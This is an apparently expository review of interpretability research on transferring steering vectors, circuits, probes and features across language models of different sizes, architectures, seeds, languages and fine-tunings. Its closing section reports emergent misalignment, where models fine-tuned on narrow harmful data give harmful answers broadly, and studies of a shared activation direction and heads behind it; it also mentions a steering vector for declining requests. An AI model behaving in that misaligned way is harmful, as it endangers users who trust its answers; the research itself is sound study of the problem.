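The third test is larger, but it is less informative than it looks. On 13 multiple-choice tasks, Bello and colleagues measured the model's preference between two answers as the difference between their scores. At each steering strength, they correlated the preferences under the transferred vector with those under the larger model's own vector. The mean correlations ran from 0.73 to 0.98 depending on the task. But both sets of preferences come from the same model answering the same questions, so they could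 correlate strongly even if the transferred vector had no effect. For example, if the unsteered preferences on three questions are 4, 0 and −3, and the model's own vector raises each by 1 while the transferred vector does nothing, the correlation is still exactly 1. They also report the average squared difference, which would reveal this failure, but only when compared with the size of the steering effect. It would be better to correlate the changes that the two vectors cause.

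Bello and colleagues also don't report steering with a random vector, or with another behaviour's vector, passed through the same map. The shared constant makes this control more important than usual. However, the dog and French outputs are so different that a constant is hard to accept as the explanation for both.

Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues transferred interventions between models in the same year. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's team mainly used a non-linear autoencoder as the map and got mixed or negative results with affine maps. Oozeer's team also trained the map on the same data they used to derive the steering vectors. A map trained that way may learn to translate only one behaviour, whereas a map trained on general text has no special information about the behaviour. Bello and colleagues' positive result is therefore more interesting for extrapolation, but it may depend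 on the models or the layers, since the two teams got different results with affine maps.

### Maps fitted from the parameters alone

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a map without running either model on any text. A language model stores an output embedding for each token, a vector of the same length as the activations. It scores a token by taking the inner product of that embedding with the final activations. Models in one family share a tokeniser, so the embedding of "wait" in one corresponds to the embedding of "wait" in the other. Lee and colleagues used 100,000 tokens to find the matrix that best turns the studied model's embeddings into the target's. They then multiplied a steering vector by this matrix and added the result to the target's activations.

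Lee and colleagues use the residual stream to explain why a map between output embeddings can work in the middle layers. Adding the output embedding of "wait" to the final activations raises that word's score. Because each layer only adds to the stream, a vector inserted earlier can persist to the end and still have some of this effect. Many steering vectors lie close to the embeddings of related words. One that made Llama 3 prefer a million dollars today to a billion next year lay near "simple" and "straightforward", and the opposite of a similar vector from a later layer lay near "wait" and "delay". The nearest words were much the same after the transfer from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion-parameter one.

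They steered Llama 3 models towards or away from seven behaviours with vectors from models of other sizes, and made four sizes of GPT-2 produce less toxic text on 1,199 prompts. In most cases the transferred vector did about as well as the target's own. For GPT-2, they used a strength of 20 on the three smaller models but 4 on the largest. The matrix supplies only a direction, not a strength, so a researcher who can't try several strengths on the target doesn't know what effect to expect.

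Their method should work for vectors that act by making certain words more likely. Whether it would work for a direction that holds an intermediate result, such as the ordinary sum Llama computes on the way to naming a month, is less clear, because later layers must process that result before it affects any word.

The method also assumes that token embeddings are arranged similarly in the two models. Lee and colleagues tested this by computing the similarity of every pair among 20,000 tokens in each model and correlating the results between models. The correlations were high in the GPT-2 family and for the output embeddings of Llama 3, but low for Gemma 2. Bello and colleagues nevertheless reported success in the Gemma 2 family with a map between activations. Dissimilar embeddings therefore make this method doubtful, but they don't rule out transferring a vector another way.

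### Several layers at once

The studies above match one layer with one layer, or ignore layers. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) learn from data which layers correspond. For each layer of the second model, their map takes a weighted average of all the first model's layers, with weights that depend on the prompt. A small network then converts the result into the second model's coordinates. They trained such maps on about 1,000 conversations for all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

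To test a map, they took 300 new prompts and checked whether each mapped activation was closer to the second model's activation for the same prompt than to its activation for any other. It was in 81% to 85% of cases, depending on which model was larger. With a fixed pairing of layers at the same relative depth, the figure was 69% to 76%. A stricter comparison of the five most likely next tokens gave overlap scores of 0.42 to 0.46, roughly the score for two lists that share three tokens. So a mapped activation usually matches the right prompt but reproduces only some of the second model's predictions. Pairs that included the Gemma model did worse than the rest.

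The learned weights mostly followed relative depth, but each layer drew on a band of neighbouring layers in the other model. Results got worse when Sudakov and colleagues restricted each layer to its single best match, which they take as evidence that layers correspond many-to-many. It might also be a statistical effect, since averaging several imperfect predictors often beats the best of them even when only one layer is the true counterpart.

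They also transferred a probe they had trained on one model's activations to detect when that model was about to answer a trivia question wrongly. They mapped another model's activations into the first model's coordinates and applied the probe there. It scored 0.66 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 to 0.66 for pairing by relative depth. The main comparison doesn't include a probe trained directly on the second model, so it doesn't show how much performance is lost in the transfer.

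A modest score like this could arise even if the models share no mechanism for knowing or not knowing the answer. Some trivia questions are hard for every model, and a probe that detects obscure questions would work on both models. Even a perfect score would be evidence only of association, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder.

### What a transferred vector shows

When a transferred vector works, the target model has a direction that produces a similar effect, and researchers can find it from ordinary activations, or even from parameters, without first trying the intervention on the target. This partly resolves the extrapolator's circle. For example, ten million tokens of ordinary text were enough to translate a vector that steers the model towards dogs, even though the text didn't contain the result of that steering.

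Adding a vector can have a similar effect in two models that use the direction differently. Suppose later layers in the studied model use a sentiment direction to choose adjectives, verbs and punctuation, while in the target model the same vector only raises the scores of a few dozen cheerful words. Adding the vector would make both models write more positive text, but removing the direction could damage the first model's ability to follow the mood of a story and leave the second almost unaffected. To find out whether the models use the direction alike, researchers would have to ablate it in both and compare the damage, or run interchange interventions in both. Bello et al. and Lee et al. added vectors but ran neither test.

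None of this helps anyone who has no access to the target's insides:

| Study | What the map needs from the target | What its use needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bello and colleagues | Activations on ten million tokens | Changing activations |
| Lee and colleagues | Output embeddings | Changing activations |
| Sudakov and colleagues (probe) | Activations on about 1,000 prompts | Reading activations |

Sudakov and colleagues list the need for access as a limitation, along with the need for a separate map for every pair of models.

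People who do have access may not need the map. Bello and colleagues derived the vector for declining requests from 256 prompts, and anyone who can change the larger model's activations could run the same prompts through it and get its own vector directly. The map took ten million tokens and about 200 minutes to train, so it saves labour only if people reuse it for many vectors, or if finding a vector is much more laborious than it was here, for instance because someone has spent weeks working out what a feature of the smaller model does. Its practical use is therefore to save labour on open models. Each successful transfer is also scientifically useful, even when it saves no labour, because it supports the assumption that two models' later layers respond similarly to matching changes.

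### Predicting an effect from measured properties

A map still leaves the size of the effect open. Perhaps researchers could measure a few properties of a model and compute from them what an intervention would do. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, provide a formula for this. They count a concept as expressed to the extent that the model gives probability to words associated with it. Let $r$ be a list with a 1 for every such word and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary, and let $p$ be the model's probabilities for the next word. Let $J$ be the matrix that says how much each word's score changes when the activations change slightly. Adding a small vector $v$ to the activations then changes the concept's total probability by approximately

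$$\mathrm{Cov}_p(r, Jv) = \sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv).$$

All three factors weight the words by their probability. Capacity, $\sigma_p(Jv)$, is how much the vector spreads the scores apart, in whatever direction. Responsiveness, $\sigma_p(r)$, depends only on how likely the concept's words already are. Alignment is the correlation between the words the vector promotes and the concept's words.

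In an invented example with a three-word vocabulary, the model gives "great" a probability of 0.2, "bad" 0.3 and "the" 0.5, and only "great" belongs to the concept. A vector raises the score of "great" by 1, lowers that of "bad" by 1 and leaves "the" unchanged. Capacity is then 0.7, responsiveness 0.4 and alignment about 0.79. Their product is 0.22, so adding a tenth of the vector should raise the probability of "great" by about 0.022. The exact increase is 0.023. If "great" had started at 0.01, responsiveness would have been only 0.1, so even a well-aligned vector would have had much less effect.

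Shafran and Geva tested the three factors with 50 concepts in four models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). For random directions, capacity closely predicted how much the whole distribution over next words would change, even at large strengths. Most of a model's sensitivity lay in a subspace with a median effective size of 23 to 47 dimensions, about 1% of the total. While the steered text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to words that were already among the most likely 2.5%.

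They then steered the models on 16,000 passages of web text and sorted the cases by whether each factor was high or low. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. When alignment was low, the vector could even make the concept it was meant to promote less likely. The best direction for a concept also varied widely with the text. In most of the models, directions for the same concept in different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, so a single steering vector can't be the best one for every context, even within one model.

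The factors also helped find better vectors. When Shafran and Geva restricted a probe's direction to the sensitive subspace, its steering score rose in all four models, from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma. Its accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

This predicts effects in advance only in a limited sense. $J$ is the derivative of the model's scores with respect to its activations, so computing it gives the effect of a tiny intervention in the same model and on the same text that the prediction is about. It also requires full access to the model's parameters. The formula still works for larger interventions, which is a substantive finding about each of the four models, but this doesn't transfer information from one model to another.

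Shafran and Geva did not report a test on an unseen model. They held back some passages when they set the thresholds for "high" and "low", but kept the model, the layer and the concept fixed. The similar pattern in all four models suggests that the same three factors will matter in a fifth, but we can't use it to predict the factors' values there.

An outsider could compute responsiveness without access to activations. It is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the total probability of the concept's words, so the provider of a closed model would only have to disclose enough of the probabilities. If responsiveness is very low, moderate steering will probably do little in that context. Capacity and alignment would have to come from a studied model through a learned map, and neither Bello and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues checked whether their maps preserve these factors. Researchers could test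 this approach on the four models that Shafran and Geva used by predicting the effects in each model from the other three and its own output probabilities. The predictions would have to be more accurate than assuming the average effect in the other three.

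## From small models to large ones and to other architectures

The four models that Shafran and Geva compared are all transformers with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Researchers often want to extend a finding to a model many times larger or to a network without attention heads. Some studies have tested whether findings extend this far by looking for the same circuit in each model.

### One circuit at several sizes

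Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of Pythia models. They chose four tasks that even small models can learn:

| Task | Prompt | Continuation the model should prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | "Mary" over "John" |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | "he" over "she" |
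| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | Numbers above 32 |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | "are" over "is" |

They measured performance in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. Each model has 154 checkpoints, spread over 300 billion tokens of training. Patching every connection in so many networks would have taken too long, so they used EAP-IG, a faster method that uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a connection carried its activation from a corrupted prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried corrupted activations.

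Models of different sizes learned the tasks after training on similar amounts of text, and all but the smallest ended up performing them about equally well. Larger models didn't always learn faster. On the indirect-object task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned at about the pace of Pythia-160M.

Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, head 5.9 stopped promoting the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", just as head 11.0 began to do more of this. A finding about a specific head can therefore become false later in the same training run, even if the model performs as well as before.

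The algorithm was more stable. For the indirect-object task, Tigges and colleagues worked it out in the finished Pythia-160M:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads pass on which name that was and where it stood.
3. Name-mover heads use this information to attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

To check each step at other checkpoints and sizes, they ablated the heads expected to carry it out and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every component that could have contributed. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It did not shift dramatically during training in any model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

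This is good evidence that the models share the outline of an algorithm, but weaker evidence that they share all of it, because the team only counted heads that passed a test for one of the known roles. A new kind of head in the largest model would show up only as a lower share for the known ones, and a share of 50% is low enough that there could be one. The team did find that the larger models, unlike Pythia-160M, also use heads that specialise in detecting duplicate tokens.

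Circuits also had more components in larger models. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 for the pronoun task to 0.9 for the greater-than task. If more heads contribute to the same function, ablating one will probably do less damage, so an effect measured in a small model may differ in size in a larger one even if both use the same algorithm.

Even the sign of a component's effect can change between model families. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of the correct name in GPT-2 small, where an earlier team had mapped the indirect-object circuit, but they lower the score of the wrong name in Pythia. Removing them should therefore improve GPT-2 small's performance and harm Pythia's. In both models, the heads seem to lower the scores of words that have already appeared and that the model is about to predict, but the names affected are different.

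Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that all their models come from one family with the same design and training set-up. Sudakov and colleagues later compared Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but they matched activations rather than circuits, so their work does not show whether the result holds for those families.

### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

A year earlier, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, had tried circuit analysis on a much larger model, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022), which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, which the model answers with A, B, C or D. They studied how Chinchilla gets from the text of the right answer to its letter, and set aside how it knows which answer is right.

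Three existing methods worked at this size. The team calculated how much each component directly adds to the score of the correct letter, looked at which tokens the heads attend to, and patched activations. Only 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive direct contributions. When the team replaced the activations of all 45 with those from a question with a different answer, Chinchilla mostly gave the letter for that question.

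Explaining what these components do was harder. One group, the "correct letter" heads, attends from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copies it. Where a head attends depends on how well a query vector from the current token matches a key vector from each earlier one. On ordinary questions, Lieberum and colleagues could reduce these vectors to three dimensions without weakening the heads' effect. They guessed that the three dimensions represent position in a list, so that a head would pick out C as the third item rather than as the letter "C".

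The guess was only partly right, because the correct letter heads respond partly to position and partly to the letters A to D themselves. Changing the punctuation between the options made no significant difference. But when the options had random letters such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, which measures how well the model predicts the answer. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

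The methods scaled to Chinchilla, but the explanation didn't fully generalise even to other prompts in the same model. Applying "these heads find the Nth item" to another model would extend a description that is already too broad for Chinchilla. Lieberum and colleagues leave open whether other models use the same or a similar algorithm.

### The support problem

The smaller models of the Chinchilla family could not have replaced the large one in this study. Lieberum and colleagues scored each model on MMLU both by the letter it chose and by the answer text it found most likely:

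| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Random guessing gives 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model has some of the knowledge but can't connect it to a letter. The team also wrote questions that required no knowledge, only picking the option that matched a given word. Both smaller models limited their answers to the four letters but chose among them at random.

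A researcher with access only to the two smaller models would have had no skill to explain, and reweighting can't fix this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the models in a target population can match answers to letters and the rest only guess. The mean drop in accuracy after ablating the most important head is then

$$0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times d,$$

where $d$ is the mean drop among the models that have the skill. If none of the studied models has it, they provide no estimate of $d$. In general, the first transport formula works only if

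$$P(z) > 0 \quad\text{wherever}\quad P^*(z) > 0,$$

so every type of model in the target population must also occur in the studied one. Statisticians call the set of types that occur in a population its support. In the tokeniser example, having only two models of one type made the estimate imprecise. With no models of a type, there is no estimate at all.

The problem also limits Tigges and colleagues' result. Comparing circuits across sizes requires tasks that small models can do, so their evidence for stable algorithms comes only from such tasks. They acknowledge that harder tasks may allow more algorithms and show different trends.

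Whether a model has a skill doesn't depend on its size alone. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that only their largest model learned to match answers to letters because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because the task is inherently hard. A small model trained on more of these questions might learn the skill too, and researchers could then study it there, although the small model might use a different mechanism. A small model may also have only part of a skill. The 7-billion-parameter model could perhaps help explain how models retrieve the knowledge, but researchers would have to study the step from text to letter in a model that can do it.

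### Transformers and Mamba

Mamba is a type of language model without attention heads. Each layer carries a summary of the text so far, called its state, and updates it with every new token instead of looking back at all earlier tokens. A short convolution also mixes each token with the few before it.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared a Mamba model of 130 million parameters with Pythia-160M. Both had learned from the same dataset and used the same tokeniser. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer of both models and ran the models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most. They also made the comparisons that were missing from Son and colleagues' study of two Gemma models:

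| Where they looked for the best match | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect score is therefore not due to architecture. Matching features tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a feature from layer 6 of Pythia's 12 usually had its counterpart around layer 12 of Mamba's 24. The two models' individual neurons, by contrast, showed almost no similarity.

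The closeness of 0.74 and 0.76 may slightly exaggerate the similarity. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and therefore twice as many autoencoder features, which makes a high best-match correlation more likely. The highest correlations are also mostly for simple features, such as those for single words or punctuation marks, which any model processing the same tokens might need. For more complex features, the correlation was usually between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that two such features may share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it.

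Wang and colleagues also looked for the induction circuit in Mamba. In a transformer, this circuit records at "Quill" that "Ada" came just before, and uses that record when "Ada" appears again. They found that Mamba relies mainly on the state in layer 17. The convolution there combines "Ada" and "Quill" one position late, at the token after "Quill", and writes the pair into the state. At the second "Ada", the model retrieves "Quill" from the state. Wang and colleagues don't know why the combination happens one token late.

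Wang and colleagues describe this as the same algorithm, because both models store a pair of neighbouring words and later look up the second by the first. From that description, one can predict that corrupting the stored pair will stop either model from continuing the pattern. But a prediction about which token to patch would fail. The transformer makes its record at "Quill", whereas in the other model, patching the layer's input to the state had no substantial effect at "Quill" and a large effect at the token after it. They compared the circuits only qualitatively, so there is no measure of how often the two would respond alike to matching interventions.

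### Similar behaviour across architectures

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) covers many more networks but examines only their outputs. It includes 1,418 model instances, counting every checkpoint separately. Of these, 1,314 come from just 18 training runs, six each for a transformer, a Mamba model and the modern recurrent network RWKV. The others are Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to 12 billion parameters.

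They recorded the probability each model gave to words in natural sentences and compared it with n-gram probabilities, which measure how likely a word is to follow the preceding $n-1$ words in the training text. Every model's predictions first resembled single-word frequencies most closely, then the frequencies of two-word sequences, then those of longer ones. Together, a word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' predictions. In the 18 parallel runs, the log-probabilities from different architectures had a correlation of at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards.

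This shows that the architectures behave alike, but it is weak evidence that they share mechanisms. All of them learn to predict the same kind of text, so any that do it well must give similar probabilities even if they compute them differently, just as Clock and Pizza networks get the same sums by different methods. A correlation over ordinary words can also hide a large difference in a skill that affects only a few of those words.

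The parallel runs were also short, each with 4,000 steps of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.1 billion tokens. In the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues studied, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion. If the timing is similar in the other architectures, the comparison ends about when these circuits begin to form.

### Mixture-of-experts and reasoning models

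The support problem can arise from a model's design or training as well as its size. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same MLP in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model has many MLPs per layer, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. An ordinary transformer has no router, so experiments on it can't show the effect of changing one.

The router can also change the effect of familiar interventions. Adding a steering vector may send a token to different experts, so the output could change abruptly as the vector gets stronger. A formula that extrapolates from tiny changes, like Shafran and Geva's, would miss such a jump. Findings about attention heads are more likely to transfer, because a mixture-of-experts design usually leaves attention unchanged. But the heads' input still includes what the experts add to the residual stream, so these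 findings also need to be checked.

Other models learn to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They can write down intermediate results and read them again later, whereas a model that answers immediately must hold every intermediate result in its activations. Ablating a head in a reasoning model might cause an error that the model corrects a few sentences later, or one that affects everything it writes afterwards. Most of the studies above measured the effect on the next token, which is a different estimand from the effect on the final answer. Models without such training may also lack any mechanism for deciding when to stop reasoning.

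Researchers can address both gaps without studying the largest systems. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, for example, are mixture-of-experts models that reason before answering, and their weights are public. Adding such models to the studied population would give it some coverage where it now has none. However, even a small open reasoning model may lack skills that a larger one has.

### A finding that started in large models

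Findings can also transfer from large closed models to smaller open ones. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a model keeps a small set of concepts available for reasoning and for reporting in words. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

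To find these concepts, they built a tool called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the activations at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, now and at later tokens, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. Combined with the output matrix, $J_\ell$ gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction at that layer. The team use the term "J-space" for the activations that one can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

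In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model named rugby. They also split other representations of such concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part had 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside part, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5%.

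These results come mainly from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team repeated the key ones on two other Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and ran some analyses on a fourth, Opus 4.6. Size also seems to matter. When models were told to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept tended to appear in the lens more often in larger models. In a much smaller model, it might appear rarely or not at all.

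At least one outside researcher has replicated some of the findings on another model family. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports the replication, on an open model, in Anthropic's collection of invited responses, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He identifies the model as Qwen 3.6 27B in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*.

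The review discusses two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that makes champagne. If the model first works out "France" and then "Paris", swapping out "France" in the middle layers should change the answer more than swapping out "Paris" there. This happened in Claude, but in Qwen both swaps worked about equally well on some of the prompts Nanda looked at. The Qwen result fits a simpler explanation, in which the model combines a general idea of Frenchness with the request for a capital without first arriving at France. Nanda still thinks the paper provides strong evidence for a working memory of intermediate concepts, with the lens as an imperfect way to read it. However, the best evidence against the simpler explanation was less clear in Qwen than in Claude.

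Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* page offers the lens for models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, and an informal project called *JLence* rebuilt the method for small Qwen and Gemma models. The calculation produces a direction for every word in any transformer, so fitting a lens to a model doesn't test the workspace claim. A test would have to show that exchanging the part inside the J-space changes the model's answers much more than exchanging the part outside it, as it does in Claude.

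Some of the workspace's contents probably depend on training data. The Anthropic team's results suggest that Claude represents concepts in English by default, even when the text is in another language. Nanda suspects that Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English. If so, someone who searched such a model's J-space only for English words could miss a concept.

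## Models that differ in seed, data or fine-tuning

Two networks with the same design can still differ in their random seed, their training text, or their fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Changing the seed is the smallest of these changes. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds for each size, making fifty runs including the original models. In these runs, the seed determines both the starting parameters and the order of the training text.

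Runs of the same size mostly ended with similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but they often gave different answers. Van der Wal's team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always choose the same option and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Agreement with the original seed peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If each model's answers are spread evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two seeds give different answers to 37.5% of the questions.

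In two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, the error jumped during training and the final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. Someone who trained only one model of this size could have got one of these failed runs without knowing it. Ten runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, since its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

Van der Wal and colleagues also sorted each run's checkpoints into five states, using parameter statistics such as size and variance. Normal runs passed through the states in order, but the two failed runs returned to earlier states and departed from the usual sequence long before their accuracy fell. States learned from models with 31 to 160 million parameters were enough to identify the two failures among the larger models. This is a useful example of transfer from small models to a larger one, although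 the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps and the test included only two failures.

### How seeds drift apart and come back together

Accuracy depends only on the chosen answer, so Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' full probabilities for the next token. After a text $s_{<t}$, they define convergence as

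$$\mathrm{conv}(s_{<t}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\left[\sum_{s} p_\theta(s \mid s_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_\theta(s \mid s_{<t})}{p_{\theta'}(s \mid s_{<t})}\right],$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the parameters of two runs with different seeds. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose one model gives "tea" a probability of 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2, while the other gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.19 in one direction and 0.22 in the other, so convergence is about −0.21.

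With five seeds of each Pythia size and 4,662 tokens of text, they found four phases:

| Training steps | What the seeds do |
|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | All give every token nearly the same probability, so they agree |
| 16 to 256 | They learn how common each token is and become more alike |
| 256 to 2,000 | They start to use the context and become less alike |
| After 2,000 | They slowly become more alike again |

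The last phase began at about the time induction heads formed. Larger models trained from different seeds became similar again faster, and the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. All of them kept getting better at predicting text, so models with different seeds can approach the right probabilities while moving away from each other.

The average also hides differences between words. Models agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the", and less on nouns and verbs. On rare words, they agreed less at the end of training than before it. Many interpretability tasks, such as naming a country's capital, require the kind of word on which models trained from different seeds agree least.

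Fehlauer and colleagues avoid correlations because two models can have a correlation close to 1 even if one is far more confident than the other. The architectures that Michaelov and colleagues found to be highly correlated may therefore still differ widely in confidence. For their largest size, 410 million parameters, Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Seed 3 is one of the two failed runs at that size and appears in four of the ten possible pairs, so the average may understate how closely normal runs agree.

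None of this shows whether the seeds work alike internally. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four seeds of a transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads in *Embryology of a Language Model*. For each token in its context, they estimated whether each head supports or opposes predicting that token, then mapped tokens with similar patterns close together. Word endings, numbers and repeated sequences occupied similar regions in all four seeds. But in the seed they analysed most closely, 95% of the variation in these patterns lay along a single axis, from tokens that most heads support to tokens that most heads oppose. Some of the resemblance between the maps may come from that axis alone.

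### From English to Chinese

Training on a different language changes the data much more than reordering the same texts. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) translated the prompts of the indirect-object task into Chinese and compared GPT-2 small with CPM, a Chinese model with the same design and number of parameters.

GPT-2 small and CPM largely follow the steps that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one. However, CPM, like Pythia, has a head that lowers the score of the wrong name, while the one in GPT-2 small lowers the score of the correct name. Language alone can't explain this difference, because Pythia was trained mainly on English text. The circuit stayed largely the same across models that differ in language, seed and other training choices, but because these all changed together, the comparison can't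 show which of them caused the difference in the head.

Zhang and colleagues also studied BLOOM-560M, a single model that handles both English and Chinese. They counted how often each head contributed strongly to the task in each language, and the two sets of counts correlated at 0.72. As a control, they compared the English counts with those from an unrelated English task, and the correlation was 0.48. Some heads are active in almost any task, so a fairly high correlation doesn't prove that two tasks share a circuit.

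The next task involved the past tense, where English changes "walk" to "walked" but Chinese leaves the verb unchanged. In Qwen2-0.5B, a head that copies the verb was active in both languages, but a past-tense head was often active only in English, and the MLPs helped to add the English ending. So a finding about the copying step might carry over to a Chinese model, but a finding about the ending would not apply there. The evidence from Chinese is weak because Qwen's top prediction was the right verb in only 26% of the Chinese examples.

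### The same heads after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can add data unlike anything in the original training, but it starts from the finished weights. This makes it a smaller change than a new seed in one important respect, because each head is still recognisable as the same head afterwards. Findings about a head identified by its position, such as head 3 of layer 21, may therefore still hold after fine-tuning, although they are useless for a model trained from a new seed.

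Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested this with a memory task. The prompt lists seven objects and their boxes, for instance a key in Box B and a lamp in Box M, and then asks what one box contains. They found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B and tried exactly the same heads in three models that other developers or they themselves had fine-tuned from it. In each model, they replaced the output of every other head with its average:

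| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, Llama's 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Guessing would score 14%, and random sets of heads of the same size scored at most 1%. The circuit therefore transfers without a new search. It performs better in the two arithmetic models than the full Llama model does.

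The heads also do the same jobs in each model. They find the requested box's position in the list, pass that position on, and fetch the object there. When the researchers patched in activations from a prompt whose answer was third in the list, the models tended to name the third object of the original list. To find out what fine-tuning had improved, the researchers copied the outputs of the fetching heads from Goat or FLoat into Llama while both models read the same prompt. This raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying outputs between unrelated models would first require learning a map from one model's coordinates to the other's.

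Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism and didn't replace it. Their data fit this conclusion, but when they searched Goat and FLoat separately, the circuits they found each had 175 heads, including most of the 72 in Llama's circuit. Someone who assumed that Llama's circuit was complete for either model would miss more than half of the heads in that model's circuit. Llama could also do the task fairly well before fine-tuning, so the result is weak evidence about skills that fine-tuning has to build from nothing. They also acknowledge that they studied only one task.

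### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can change its behaviour far outside that subject. For example, a model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice may start to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that versions of one model fine-tuned on different harmful datasets share a direction in their activations linked to the bad behaviour.

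*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined attention heads in three such versions of Qwen2.5-3B. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in all three versions, and activations from these heads in one version could partly replace those in another.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the evidence for a shared direction is independent across datasets but not across base models. Every version began as the same published network. If that network already had a direction for malicious characters, training on different harmful datasets could have converged on it. A base model that represents such characters differently might change in another way.

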